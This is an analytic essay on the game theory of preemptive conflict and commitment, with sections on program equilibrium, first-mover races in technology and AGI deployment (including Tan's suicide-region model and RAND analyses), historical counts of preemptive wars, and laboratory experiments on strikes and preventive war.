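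However, when two commitments each depend on the other, it can be impossible to keep both. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices could satisfy both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the text of the other rather than on the resulting action. For example, a shop could promise to match whatever price its competitor has printed, and any two advertisements of this form would determine two definite prices.

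Each side chooses a commitment device, which specifies one action for every device the other side might choose, so every pair of devices produces exactly one outcome. The devices are voluntary because each side can instead choose an action without letting the other side's device respond to it. In one of the paper's examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching to a tough one, because the other spouse's lawyer would then be aggressive.

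*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) had developed a version for computers. Each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action, or a probability for each of several actions. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma as a program that cooperates if the opponent is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects.

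This would solve the gunslinger problem between A and B. If both submit the exact-copy program, they keep the peace and get 0.5 each. If one side submits anything else, the other's exact-copy program attacks, so the side that deviated gets at most 0.4 instead of the 0.55 it would get by attacking a trusting rival.

Kalai and colleagues prove that for any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a set of voluntary devices whose equilibria can produce every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. This minimum is the most a player can get when the other tries to keep that player's payoff low. In the split of 10, the minimum is 3, so devices could support any division from 7–3 to 3–7.

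The proof uses lotteries that neither side can rig, which can help when the sides can't share a prize. For example, two princes could each put the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. They agree beforehand that the first prince gets the throne if the numbers match and the second gets it if they don't. Either prince can make the odds even by choosing his number at random. Powell objected that the loser of a lottery might fight anyway, and the devices solve this problem only if they really stop him from fighting. Tennenholtz's result doesn't cover such joint lotteries. In one game the paper analyzes, his programs can give two equal players at most 3⅛ each, while joint lotteries can give them 5.

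### When the commitments are hard to read

These results assume that each side's device can read the other's accurately. The exact-copy program breaks easily, because it would attack a program that behaved identically but contained one extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the opponent's program and respond to what it does, so two opponents that act alike are treated alike. But two programs that simply simulate each other may never finish.

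Another kind of program cooperates only if it can find a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier work had proved that two such programs cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other. The paper then lets each program see only part of its opponent. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, the less the programs could see, the less cooperation they could sustain. If they see nothing, they are playing the ordinary game.

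The gunslinger numbers can be used to work out how accurate detection must be. Suppose a side that plans to attack has a chance *r* of being detected. Cheating is worth 0.55 if it goes undetected and 0.4 if it doesn't, so honesty is the better choice when *r* is above one third. Now suppose each honest side also has a 10% chance of mistaking the other for a cheat. In 19% of honest pairs, at least one side attacks by mistake. This lowers the value of honesty from 0.5 to 0.481, and *r* then has to be above 46% for honesty to be the better choice.

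Governments can publish laws and treaties, but a rival can't tell from them what a cabinet would do in a crisis. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* suggests that computer systems could be much better than people at showing how they work and at making conditional commitments. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret an opponent's code without a formal proof. This makes reading code more practical, but the interpretation can be wrong in both of the ways just described.

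Accurate reading doesn't entirely end the race to commit first either. Program equilibrium assumes that each player chooses its program without seeing the other's. If A can instead publish a program that always demands 7 before B chooses, B's best reply is still to take 3. The gunslingers don't have this problem, because if one publishes the exact-copy program first, the other does best to copy it.

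### When several splits seem fair

Two sides that both want to make conditional commitments still have to choose matching ones. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office with a very large number of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two sides would probably choose matching commitments if they could talk first. But "I will accept 4 if you take 6, and otherwise I will fight" is as stable as an even split once both sides adopt it. A side that can't win by committing to 7 may therefore hurry to commit to the version of fairness that suits it best.

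The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying safe Pareto improvements, which don't require the sides to agree on what is fair. In a safe Pareto improvement, the sides change how they negotiate in a way that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. One method is to make conflict less destructive while each side keeps bargaining as if it would be just as bad as before. For example, two AI systems with incompatible demands might fight for control without using a doomsday device that one of them would otherwise have triggered.

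When two sides make conflict less damaging, it is hard to get them to keep bargaining as they did before. Suppose A and B agree on a milder kind of conflict, so that each gets 1 instead of nothing when both commit to 7. If each still commits 40% of the time, each now expects 4.36 instead of 4.2. But committing is now less risky, so it is the better choice whenever the other side's chance of committing is below one half. In the new symmetric equilibrium, each commits half the time, they clash 25% of the time, and each expects only 4.

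## Races to deploy a technology first

Deploying a new technology can also be a commitment, because it is hard to undo. Rivals may hurry to deploy if each believes that coming second is much worse than coming first, even if neither plans to attack or threaten the other. Economists studied such races between companies long before anyone applied the theory to AI, and found that fear of a rival often makes companies move too early but can also make them wait too long.

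### How fear of coming second brings adoption forward

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) presents the classic model, in which two companies can adopt a new technology at any time. Suppose the technology is a machine whose price in year *t* is (10 − *t*)² until it reaches zero in year 10. It costs 100 now, 64 in year 2, 25 in year 5 and 4 in year 8. The market will last 20 years. A company earns 10 a year while it alone has the machine and 4 a year once both have it. A company without the machine earns nothing.

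Once one company has adopted, the other does best to wait until year 8. It then pays 4 to adopt and earns 4 a year for 12 years, which leaves it with 44. A company that was sure of going first would adopt in year 5. It would pay 25 to adopt, then earn 10 a year for three years and 4 a year for the next 12, which would leave it with 53.

But neither company can be sure of going first. If one plans to adopt in year 5, the other would do better by adopting slightly earlier than by following and getting 44, which gives the first a reason to move earlier still. This stops in year 2, when the leader pays 64 for the machine and is also left with 44, so neither company gains by going earlier. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the threat of preemption equalizes the leader's and follower's payoffs when there are two companies, but not always when there are more.

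The companies can avoid the rush if the first adoption would spoil something they both value. Suppose their old machines earn each of them 3.5 a year until somebody adopts. Either company could then get at most about 73.6 by adopting alone, in year 6.75. If both wait and adopt together shortly before year 10, each gets about 75.1. Fudenberg and Tirole show that late adoption by both is an equilibrium when the gain from preemption is small enough. A rush in year 2 is also an equilibrium, although it leaves each company with only 51. As in an assurance game, each company is willing to wait only if it expects the other to wait.

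Whether companies rush to deploy also depends on how quickly they can respond to each other. In Steg (2016), *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, two companies that can act only on set dates have only one equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy, and it approaches the early rush as the dates get closer together. A company that adopts one date early has the market to itself until the next date, and this small gain is enough to make it abandon a plan to wait. The companies can keep to the plan if they can respond instantly or are willing to ignore very small gains.

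### When both rivals wait

A company that is unsure what an invention will be worth has a reason to delay paying for it. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studies two companies competing for a patent whose value rises and falls at random. If the value varies by about 20% a year with no upward trend and the interest rate is 4%, Weeds's formula implies that a company with no rival should invest only when the project's expected value reaches twice its cost. If a rival could take the whole prize by investing first, the company would have to invest as soon as the value covered the cost.

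In Weeds's main model, investing first gives a company only a head start, because a discovery can come at any time and the rival can still make it first. The investment also makes waiting less attractive to the rival, so the rival invests sooner. Each company may therefore hold back for fear of starting a race. Weeds compares the companies to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints for the finish.

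Both companies are more likely to wait when the patent's value is more volatile, when discoveries take longer, or when they discount the future more heavily. They may even wait too long, each investing later than it would without a rival, and then both spend heavily at the same time. But unless they trust each other to wait, one may still invest early only because it fears that the other will, which Weeds calls "attack as a means of defence".

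Anyone assessing a race to deploy a technology should ask whether the first to deploy wins outright or only gets a head start, and how soon the other side could respond.

### Why a bigger catastrophe might not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first released in December 2025) argues that the risk of a catastrophic failed deployment does not make two rivals more careful if the catastrophe would harm both equally. The paper applies this argument to the race for AGI.

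In Tan's model a developer pays *I* to deploy its system. With probability *q* the system works as intended and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs the leader and the follower *D* each. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − *q*)*D*, is the same in both lines. If a developer thinks that its rival will deploy unless it does so first, it has to choose between these two payoffs, and the damage cancels out. It does better to lead if

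*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*q*).

This is the preemption threshold, and *D* doesn't appear in it. Whether deployment is worth its risk is a separate question. For that, the leader's payoff has to be above zero, which requires

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*q*).

Suppose deployment costs 1 unit and has a 50% chance of success, failure would do 10 units of damage to each side, and the follower gets none of the prize. Deployment is worth its risk to the leader only when the prize exceeds 12, but rivals deploy once it exceeds 2. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". A planner who counted the damage to both sides would wait for a prize of 22. If failure would instead do 100 units of damage to each side, deployment would be worth its risk to the leader only above 102, but rivals would still deploy at 2.

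(Tan's paper writes the width of the region as the lower threshold minus the upper one, which reverses its sign. The width in the example is 12 − 2 = 10, and it grows by 1 for each unit added to *D*. The conclusion that a worse catastrophe widens the region is correct.)

### When each side thinks it is the safer developer

The damage no longer cancels out if a developer thinks its rival's system is more likely to fail than its own. The developer then believes that going first reduces the chance of catastrophe. Tan calls this extra reason to lead the "saviour premium". It equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of success.

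If a developer gives its own system a 50% chance of success and its rival's 45%, the premium is 0.5 and the preemption threshold falls from 2 to 1. If it gives its rival's system only 40%, the premium is 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if there were no prize. If the catastrophe would cost 100, a difference of one percentage point would be enough to cover the cost of deployment. The developers who worry most about a catastrophe may therefore be the quickest to deploy.

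Both sides can reason this way at once, although at least one must be wrong. Tan finds similar reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. However, the premium exists only if the rival would otherwise deploy. If the rival would have waited, a developer that rushes ahead adds an unnecessary risk.

### What if neither side deploys?

Tan's preemption threshold compares leading with following, but it is also possible that neither side deploys. Suppose the prize is 8, well inside the suicide region. Leading is worth (0.5 × 8) − 5 − 1 = −2, following is worth −5, and each side gets 0 if neither deploys. A developer that expects its rival to wait should therefore wait too.

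Suppose that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first, and the loser doesn't pay the cost of deployment. Each then expects −3.5 if both try, which is better than the −5 it would get by letting its rival lead. This makes the race an assurance game. If the rival will try to deploy with probability *p*, waiting is worth −5*p* and trying to deploy is worth −2(1 − *p*) − 3.5*p*. Waiting is better as long as *p* is below about 57%.

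The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal to this limit, as the table shows for the same prize of 8.

| Cost of catastrophe to each side | Leading is worth | Following is worth | Waiting is best if the rival's chance of deploying is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | never best |
| 7 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 25% |
| 10 | −2 | −5 | 57% |
| 20 | −7 | −10 | 82% |
| 100 | −47 | −50 | 97% |

Leading is always worth 3 more than following, which is the cancellation Tan describes. But the catastrophe deters a developer that thinks its rival might wait, and a worse catastrophe deters it more. *D* cancels completely only if the rival is certain to deploy.

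The same assumption explains much of Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence. In Tan's nuclear version, a worse war makes a first strike less attractive, because a state that waits expects its rival to hold back, so it survives and gets about 0. A developer that waits in the AI version expects its rival to go ahead. Tan treats the two differently because a nuclear attacker has to fear retaliation, while nobody could retaliate against the winner of an AGI race. But even without retaliation, a deployer in the suicide region expects to do worse by deploying than by waiting if its rival would have waited too.

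Mutual waiting may also be worth more than 0, because Tan assumes that longer safety research makes success more likely. If research raised the chance of success from 50% to 80%, leading would be worth 3.4 and following would be worth −2. A developer with an even chance of leading could then expect 0.7.

Tan replies to this kind of objection that the race is already under way, so a developer should take its rival's acceleration as given. As evidence, Tan notes that the United States and China sped up their work while experts were warning of extinction, and that in 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable AI. This is good evidence that developers are in a hurry, but not that each is certain its rival would deploy a system with an even chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer can speed up its research and still wait to deploy. And some of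 the hurry may come from people who think a catastrophe would be small or unlikely, and who would deploy regardless of what their rivals did.

Tan's argument is stronger as a warning about fear. If each side would lose 10 in the catastrophe, a developer will deploy once it is only about 57% sure that its rival will. Even a small share of developers who would deploy regardless can start the chain of suspicion that Baliga and Sjöström describe, if the others are unsure enough of one another's motives.

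### The RAND models: when restraint is possible

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is about an earlier decision, how fast to develop AGI. In the model, each of two countries chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but if either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss that represents the risk of catastrophe.

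Suppose the country that deploys first gets 10 and the other gets 2, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of being first. The table shows one country's expected payoff at different levels of the shared cost.

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only the other accelerates | 3 | 1 |

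With a shared cost of 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both accelerate and get 5 instead of the 6 they would get if neither did. With a shared cost of 3, they are in an assurance game. Abraham and colleagues put the boundary where the shared cost equals the amount by which a country raises its expected prize by accelerating alone. That amount is 2 in this example, because accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points and the prize for winning is 8 more than the prize for losing.

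This is consistent with Tan's algebra. If the other country accelerates, accelerating in reply gains 2 whether the shared cost is 1 or 3, so the cost cancels out here too. The shared cost matters only to a country that thinks the other might hold back. The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because Abraham and colleagues leave the other country's choice open, while Tan assumes the other country has already chosen.

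The model also assumes that both countries see the risks and benefits the same way. If one thinks the shared cost is 1 and the other thinks it is 3, the first will accelerate. If the second knows this, it will accelerate too, because doing so gets it 3 instead of 1. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, restraint is the better choice in a single decision only if both governments think the shared cost is high enough and each is confident enough that the other will hold back.

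A longer race can make restraint possible even when the shared cost is low. In another version of the model, AGI might arrive in any round, and until then each country earns something from its progress. The countries agree to hold back, and if either accelerates, both do so from then on. Suppose the shared cost is 1, and each country earns 1 per round while both hold back and 0.8 while both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone earns 1.2 in that round. The agreement holds as long as the chance that AGI arrives in any round is below 50%. Above that, the race is likely to end too soon for the later losses to outweigh the gain from accelerating first.

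Such an agreement therefore becomes weaker as AGI gets closer, when breaking it would be most dangerous. It also depends on each country being able to detect that the other has accelerated, and on both benefiting more in the meantime from restraint than from rushing. Investors and governments that want results soon may doubt that restraint is more beneficial.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time. Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues that a large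 enough shared danger can change the game, but the two analyses disagree about whether repetition alone helps.

### Making the leader pay more for a failure

The first of Tan's two proposed remedies is liability that falls only on the developer that deploys. This liability doesn't cancel out, because the follower doesn't pay it. The developer would have to deposit the money beforehand, since nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. An independent custodian could hold the money in escrow or as a catastrophe bond, and the developer would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate.

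In the example, a liability of 10 raises the preemption threshold from 2 to 12, the point at which deployment is worth its risk to the leader. A liability of 20, twice the damage to each side, raises it to the planner's threshold of 22. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, so the remedy suits disasters that people would survive.

In the formula, a developer pays the liability only if its system fails, whereas under the proposal it loses the deposit for deploying without a certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. A certain loss deters more than a 50% chance of the same loss, so a deposit of 10 under the proposal would deter as much as a liability of 20 in the formula. The result also depends heavily on how good the certificates are, because a developer that gets one keeps its money.

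Smaller liabilities look more useful if both developers can wait. With a prize of 8, a liability of 4 for failure raises the preemption threshold only to 6, so a developer certain that its rival will deploy should still go first. But leading now means a loss of 4 instead of 2, and waiting is better as long as the rival's chance of deploying is below 89%, up from 57%.

Enforcing the deposit is the harder problem. A government can demand one from companies under its control, but no higher authority can take one from the United States or China. Tan also concedes that a developer might gladly forfeit the money if winning gave it total dominance.

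### Sharing the prize

The other remedy is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize, which makes following more attractive and leading less so. The table shows the effect in the example, with the last column again assuming a prize of 8.

| Follower's share | Rivals deploy once the prize exceeds | Worth the risk to the leader above | Waiting is best if the rival's chance of deploying is below |
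|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 12 | 57% |
| 25% | 4 | 16 | 86% |
| 40% | 10 | 20 | always best |
| 45.5% | 22 | 22 | always best |

A share of 5/11, or about 45%, closes the gap and makes both thresholds equal to the planner's. Smaller shares do little to narrow the gap, and a share of 25% widens it from 10 to 12, because the leader keeps less of the prize and needs a larger prize to justify the risk. In the assurance game, however, the same 25% makes developers much more willing to wait.

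An equal split would remove the race. Leading would then be worth 1 less than following, because deploying subtracts 1 from the leader's payoff alone, so each side would prefer the other to go first. This could delay a safe and valuable system. Tan accepts the delay as a margin of safety, since people can recover from a late deployment but not from global ruin.

This remedy requires the winner to keep its promise to share. Tan suggests doing this through a treaty with a windfall clause, which would redistribute the profits from AGI after it arrives. But Tan also assumes that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can get its way against all rivals indefinitely. A winner that strong could ignore the treaty. A declining state faces the same commitment problem when a rising one promises to be generous later, but the follower in this race has even less power to object. If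 a rival doesn't believe it will get 45%, the remedy has no effect.

If the leader's advantage were smaller, its promise to share the prize would be easier to enforce, because the follower could still withhold trade, chips or military cooperation. But the follower would then already have some share of the prize, so there would be less of a race. The promise is therefore hardest to make believable in the cases where sharing is most necessary in Tan's model.

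### Inspections and warning shots

Inspections can calm a race while the rivals are far from success. Tan notes that if a developer can confirm that its rival won't be able to deploy for years, it can ignore the preemption threshold and decide whether deployment is worth the risk. But if inspections show that the rival is almost ready, the slower developer may rush out an unsafe system. With a prize of 8 and no sharing, learning that the rival's chance of deploying is 60% rather than 40% is enough to make a developer race instead of wait. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing, so that a developer who learns it is behind has less to lose.

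Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster would make the rivals more cautious, although some people expect it to, because it would raise their estimates of *D*, which cancels out. The disaster might even speed up the race if each side thinks that it is the safer one.

This again assumes that the rival will deploy. If a disaster made both sides raise their estimate of *D* from 10 to 20, each would tolerate an 82% chance that the other will deploy, up from 57%. A disaster would probably also make both less confident that their own systems will work. If each lowered its estimate of success from 50% to 25%, even Tan's preemption threshold would double, from 2 to 4. The worst case would be a disaster that each side blamed on the other's carelessness, because each would then trust its rival's system less and its own as much as before.

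## Checking the theory against wars and experiments

In theory, modest parameter values are enough to make two frightened states attack each other. Real governments seem to attack out of fear very rarely, although people in laboratory games do so quite often.

### How many wars began out of fear

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816. He counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon. Scholars usually report his count as three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

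Even these three cases are disputed, and a strict count could include only one or none of them. German leaders also feared how strong Russia would be by 1917, Mao was eager to send troops months before United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, and Israel also wanted to end a blockade.

For comparison, *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) uses a list of 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties. Three wars out of 79 is about 4%. RAND also describes preemptive attacks as "quite rare".

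Reiter's explanation is that attacking first is politically damaging. Leaders want their own public, their allies and neutral states to see them as the victim, and a government that fires first usually loses that status. In the assurance game where a surprise attack does great damage, a side strikes once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above one sixth. If blame for striking lowers its payoff by 2, this threshold rises to one half, so a government can be quite frightened of an attack and still wait.

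This restraint is weaker when everyone can see that an attack is coming. RAND finds that the political damage is most significant when other countries don't see the threat as dire. International law similarly accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defense, but usually not a preventive one.

### What a count of wars leaves out

One reply to Reiter is that successful deterrence leaves no war to count, so a list of wars can't show how often crises end in a preemptive attack. If there have been 30 crises since 1816 in which both sides had a lot to gain by striking first, three preemptive wars would mean that one in ten ended that way. If there have been 300, the rate is one in a hundred.

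Fear of preemption may also have made governments more careful. Preemption was a central concern of nuclear strategists during the Cold War, and both superpowers paid for missile submarines that could survive a first strike. If those submarines are why neither side attacked, the danger was real even though no nuclear war happened. But this argument fits any count of preemptive wars, however low, so it can't establish how large the danger was. It helps to study decisions not to attack as well as wars. RAND does some of this by including Israel's restraint in 1973 and the times when the United States considered preventive war against the Soviet Union and China.

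Motives can also be mixed, since a government might fear both an attack next week and a decline over the next decade. RAND puts preemption and prevention at opposite ends of a continuum and calls everything along it "anticipatory attack". Counting a war as preemptive only when fear of imminent attack was the main motive excludes many wars to which that fear contributed.

The most important reply is that a first-strike advantage can cause wars that nobody would call preemptive. *Preemptive War*, a page from the online course Game Theory 101, points out that first-strike advantages rarely exceed the costs of war, so we should expect few preemptive wars. But both it and Fearon argue that smaller advantages can still contribute to other kinds of war.

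Suppose A and B, whose combined war costs are 0.2, go through 100 disputes. In each one they overrate their chances of winning by a combined amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3. If striking first gives no advantage, they fight when the combined error is above 0.2, which happens in about 33 disputes. With a first-strike advantage of 0.1, they fight when it is above 0.1, which happens in about 67. Half of the wars in the second case would not have happened without the advantage. Reiter's count would include none of these wars, because none of the attackers expected to be attacked.

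Reiter's finding is therefore good evidence that fear of an imminent attack is seldom the main cause of a war, but much weaker evidence that first-strike advantages are harmless.

### Wars started by states that wanted no change

Lindley estimates that 29% of the 79 wars, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on the coding rules. Lindley's results seem to contradict Reiter's because the two counted different things.

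Lindley's databases record which state started each war and which states were "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to change the status quo. When a state content with the status quo attacked a revisionist one, Lindley assumes it was trying to forestall a threat. The databases don't record how soon the attacker expected that threat to arrive, so he can't separate preemption from prevention. If Reiter's three wars are all among Lindley's 23, the other 20 would be mainly preventive.

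Lindley's rule could also misclassify some wars. A satisfied state might attack because of a provocation or a treaty obligation, and a revisionist state might attack out of fear. But the balance of power supports his interpretation. The states that started the wars he codes as preemptive or preventive had, on average, less than half the power of their targets, measured by population, industry and military strength. Revisionist attackers had at least twice the power of their targets. A state that attacks a much stronger rival probably thinks that waiting would be worse.

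The share of such wars has also grown, from 15–18% in 1815–1900 to 30–39% after 1945. In earlier work with Ryan Schildkraut on the same wars, Lindley found that the states that started wars won 73% of them in the nineteenth century but only 33% after 1945. These figures cover attackers of every kind, so they don't measure the value of surprise. Still, they are a reason to doubt a general who promises that striking first will bring victory.

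People who worry about the rise of China often quote a much higher figure, 75%. It comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, who examined 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. This is a share of selected rivalries, not of all wars or disputes, and it doesn't show who attacked or why. A declining power may have struck to stop its rival's rise, or the rising power may have attacked once it was strong enough.

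### Strikes with nothing to gain

Laboratory experiments can test whether people attack when they have no material reason to. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of people accumulated earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other, which gained the attacker nothing except safety. The deactivated player lost everything earned so far, earned much less from then on and could no longer strike back.

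Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. In some versions, up to 80% of participants struck. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust could greatly reduce hostility. Players thus mostly feared a type of opponent who was very rare, much as a small doubt about motives spreads in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

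In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic used a game designed to measure attacks that people make because they believe they need to defend themselves. Under certain circumstances, people will pay to protect what they have left, even though they would earn more by staying passive. The mere presence of a threat can be enough to make them do this, even when it is unreasonable to expect anyone to carry it out.

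Abbink, Dong and Huang added weapons in *Arms Races and Conflict* (2019). They paired 228 students in Melbourne for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. The rockets produced nothing. A strike cost $1.50 and ruined the player with fewer rockets, or both players if they had the same number. Players who cared only about money, and knew the others did too, would never have bought a rocket or attacked.

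In the basic version, 13 of 29 pairs (45%) ended in a strike. One player got ahead in 17 pairs, and in nine of those the leader struck as soon as they had one more rocket than the other. The advantage might have disappeared in the next round, so these strikes partly resemble preventive ones. A strike could also save money, since a player who expected the other to keep arming might otherwise spend another $10 or so on rockets. Fear was probably the main motive, but this game doesn't isolate it as well as Abbink and de Haan's. Three of the 13 strikes came in the last round, when the attacker had nothing left to fear, so spite may explain those.

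When players couldn't see how many rockets the other had, only 3 of 29 pairs (10%) ended in a strike, and one of the three attackers said it was a mistake. In 16 pairs, one player secretly got ahead, but none of these players struck. This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's finding that secrecy can cause preventive war, because secrecy hid different things in the two cases. In the experiment, players couldn't tell whether an attack would work now, and an attacker who guessed wrong would be ruined. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the attacker is confident of its present strength but can't tell whether its rival is about to catch up.

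A small inequality was dangerous. When one player started half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be equal, 21 of 30 pairs (70%) ended in a strike. In 15 of those 21, the players were only half a rocket apart at the time. But in seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace, one player was at least one and a half rockets ahead. This fits Chassang and Padro i Miquel's argument that very unequal rivals can be safer than nearly equal ones, although nine pairs is a small sample.

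Abbink and colleagues then kept the unequal start but let the players bargain over $7 each round. If they agreed on a split, each received their share instead of their lottery earnings for that round. A strike by either player ended the bargaining for good. Now that players had something to lose from a war, they were much less likely to start one, and strikes fell from 70% to 27%. They still prepared for war, spending about as much on rockets as before.

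Students most likely struck so much more often than governments do because the experiments left out what Reiter thinks holds leaders back. The players were anonymous, so nobody could blame them. A successful strike cost very little, and nobody died. The players also had many opportunities to strike. In the basic version, a 45% chance of a strike over 13 rounds works out to only about 4.5% per round if the chance is the same in every round.

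### Experiments on shifting power

Other experiments test the commitment problem behind preventive war. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley recruited 72 students to play Fearon's power-shift game. One player proposed how to divide a prize worth 1, and the second could accept or fight, at a cost of 0.2 to each. The second player had a 70% chance of winning a fight in the first round but only 30% afterward. The winner took the whole prize for as long as the game continued.

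Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each round. With a 70% chance of continuing, fighting immediately was worth about 2.1 to the declining player. Waiting was worth only about 1.6 even if they received the whole prize in the first round, so they should always have fought. With a 30% chance, fighting was worth 0.8 and waiting could be worth up to about 1.07, so an offer of 0.73 or more should have prevented a fight.

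The students played everyone else in their session once, then played them all again. The second time through, they refused 63% of first-round offers when the game was likely to continue and 51% when it wasn't. This difference is only suggestive (p = 0.08, one-sided test). It was much clearer for offers of at least 0.7, of which they refused 61% when the game was likely to continue and 35% when it wasn't. The first time through, the refusal rates across all offers were almost the same (54% and 55%), so the students seem to have needed practice.

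The result goes against the common advice that rivals cooperate better if they expect to keep meeting. A declining side that expects a long future also expects to live with worse terms for a long time. Tingley reports that Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas independently found the same pattern using a different model. But students refused about half the offers in the short game, where theory predicted no wars, partly because the average offer there was only 0.63, too low to satisfy a player who understood the odds.

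*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a larger test with 470 students in Nanjing. In the main version, the rising player offered a share of 10 tokens in the first stage and a share of another 10 in the second. In either stage, the declining player could instead fight for all 20, but each side would lose 5 tokens. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and 30% in the second. Fighting at once was worth 11 tokens on average (0.8 × 20 − 5), more than the 10 the rising player could hand over before the odds changed. The table shows how often the declining player fought in the first stage in seven versions of the game.

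| Version | Fighting at once is worth | Does theory predict war? | Fought at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 11 | Yes | 57% |
| Chance of winning falls from 70% instead of 80% | 9 | No | 41% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | 11 | No | 44% |
| Players can chat before each game | 11 | Yes | 29% |
| Same two players meet for 20 games | 11 | Yes | 37% |
| War costs each side 9 | 7 | No | 27% |
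| War costs each side 1 | 15 | Yes | 72% |

Without chat or repeated meetings, war was always more common where theory predicted it. But the theory predicts war either always or never, and the students were far less consistent. The gap was widest when the cost of war changed. If the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage, the declining player fought only 8% of the time when war cost 9, but 65% of the time when it cost 1. The offer was the same in both cases, so the declining players were weighing what they could gain by fighting as well as how fair the offer was.

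Binding the rising player's second offer helped less than it should have, partly because the rising player often offered too little. The two offers had to total at least 11 to match what the declining player expected from war, and 42% of the time they totaled less. The declining player fought in 60% of those cases, compared with 32% when the total was high enough.

Two minutes of free conversation roughly halved the rate of war, even though nothing the players said was binding. Meeting the same partner repeatedly also made war less common. Each new game started with the original odds, so the declining player could punish a mean offer in the next game and the rising player could earn a reputation for generosity. This seems to contradict Tingley, but in Tingley's experiment a longer future meant living longer with the new balance of power.

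In both experiments only the declining player could start a war, so fear of being attacked can't explain any of these results. Abbink and colleagues designed their game this way to separate prevention from preemption.

### Choosing a starting rate

Someone judging a real crisis needs to know how often crises lead to preemptive war, not what share of wars were preemptive. One database Lindley uses covers about 2,300 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used military force. Only 79 of them, about one in 30, became major wars. If all three of Reiter's cases count as preemptive, fewer than two disputes in a thousand became preemptive wars.

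Most of those disputes were never close to war, so this rate is too low for a crisis in which armies are mobilizing. If a tenth of the disputes were that serious, the rate among them would be about 1.3%. About 1% is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for a serious crisis, though it could easily be several times too high or too low.

The details of the crisis should then change the estimate, perhaps by a lot. Suppose both sides' forces are vulnerable to surprise, officers are counting the days lost by waiting, and nobody could stop the response to an incident. If this combination is 20 times as common in crises that end in a preemptive attack as in those that don't, an estimate of 1% should rise to about 17%. In the assurance game, a vulnerable side strikes at roughly that level of fear.

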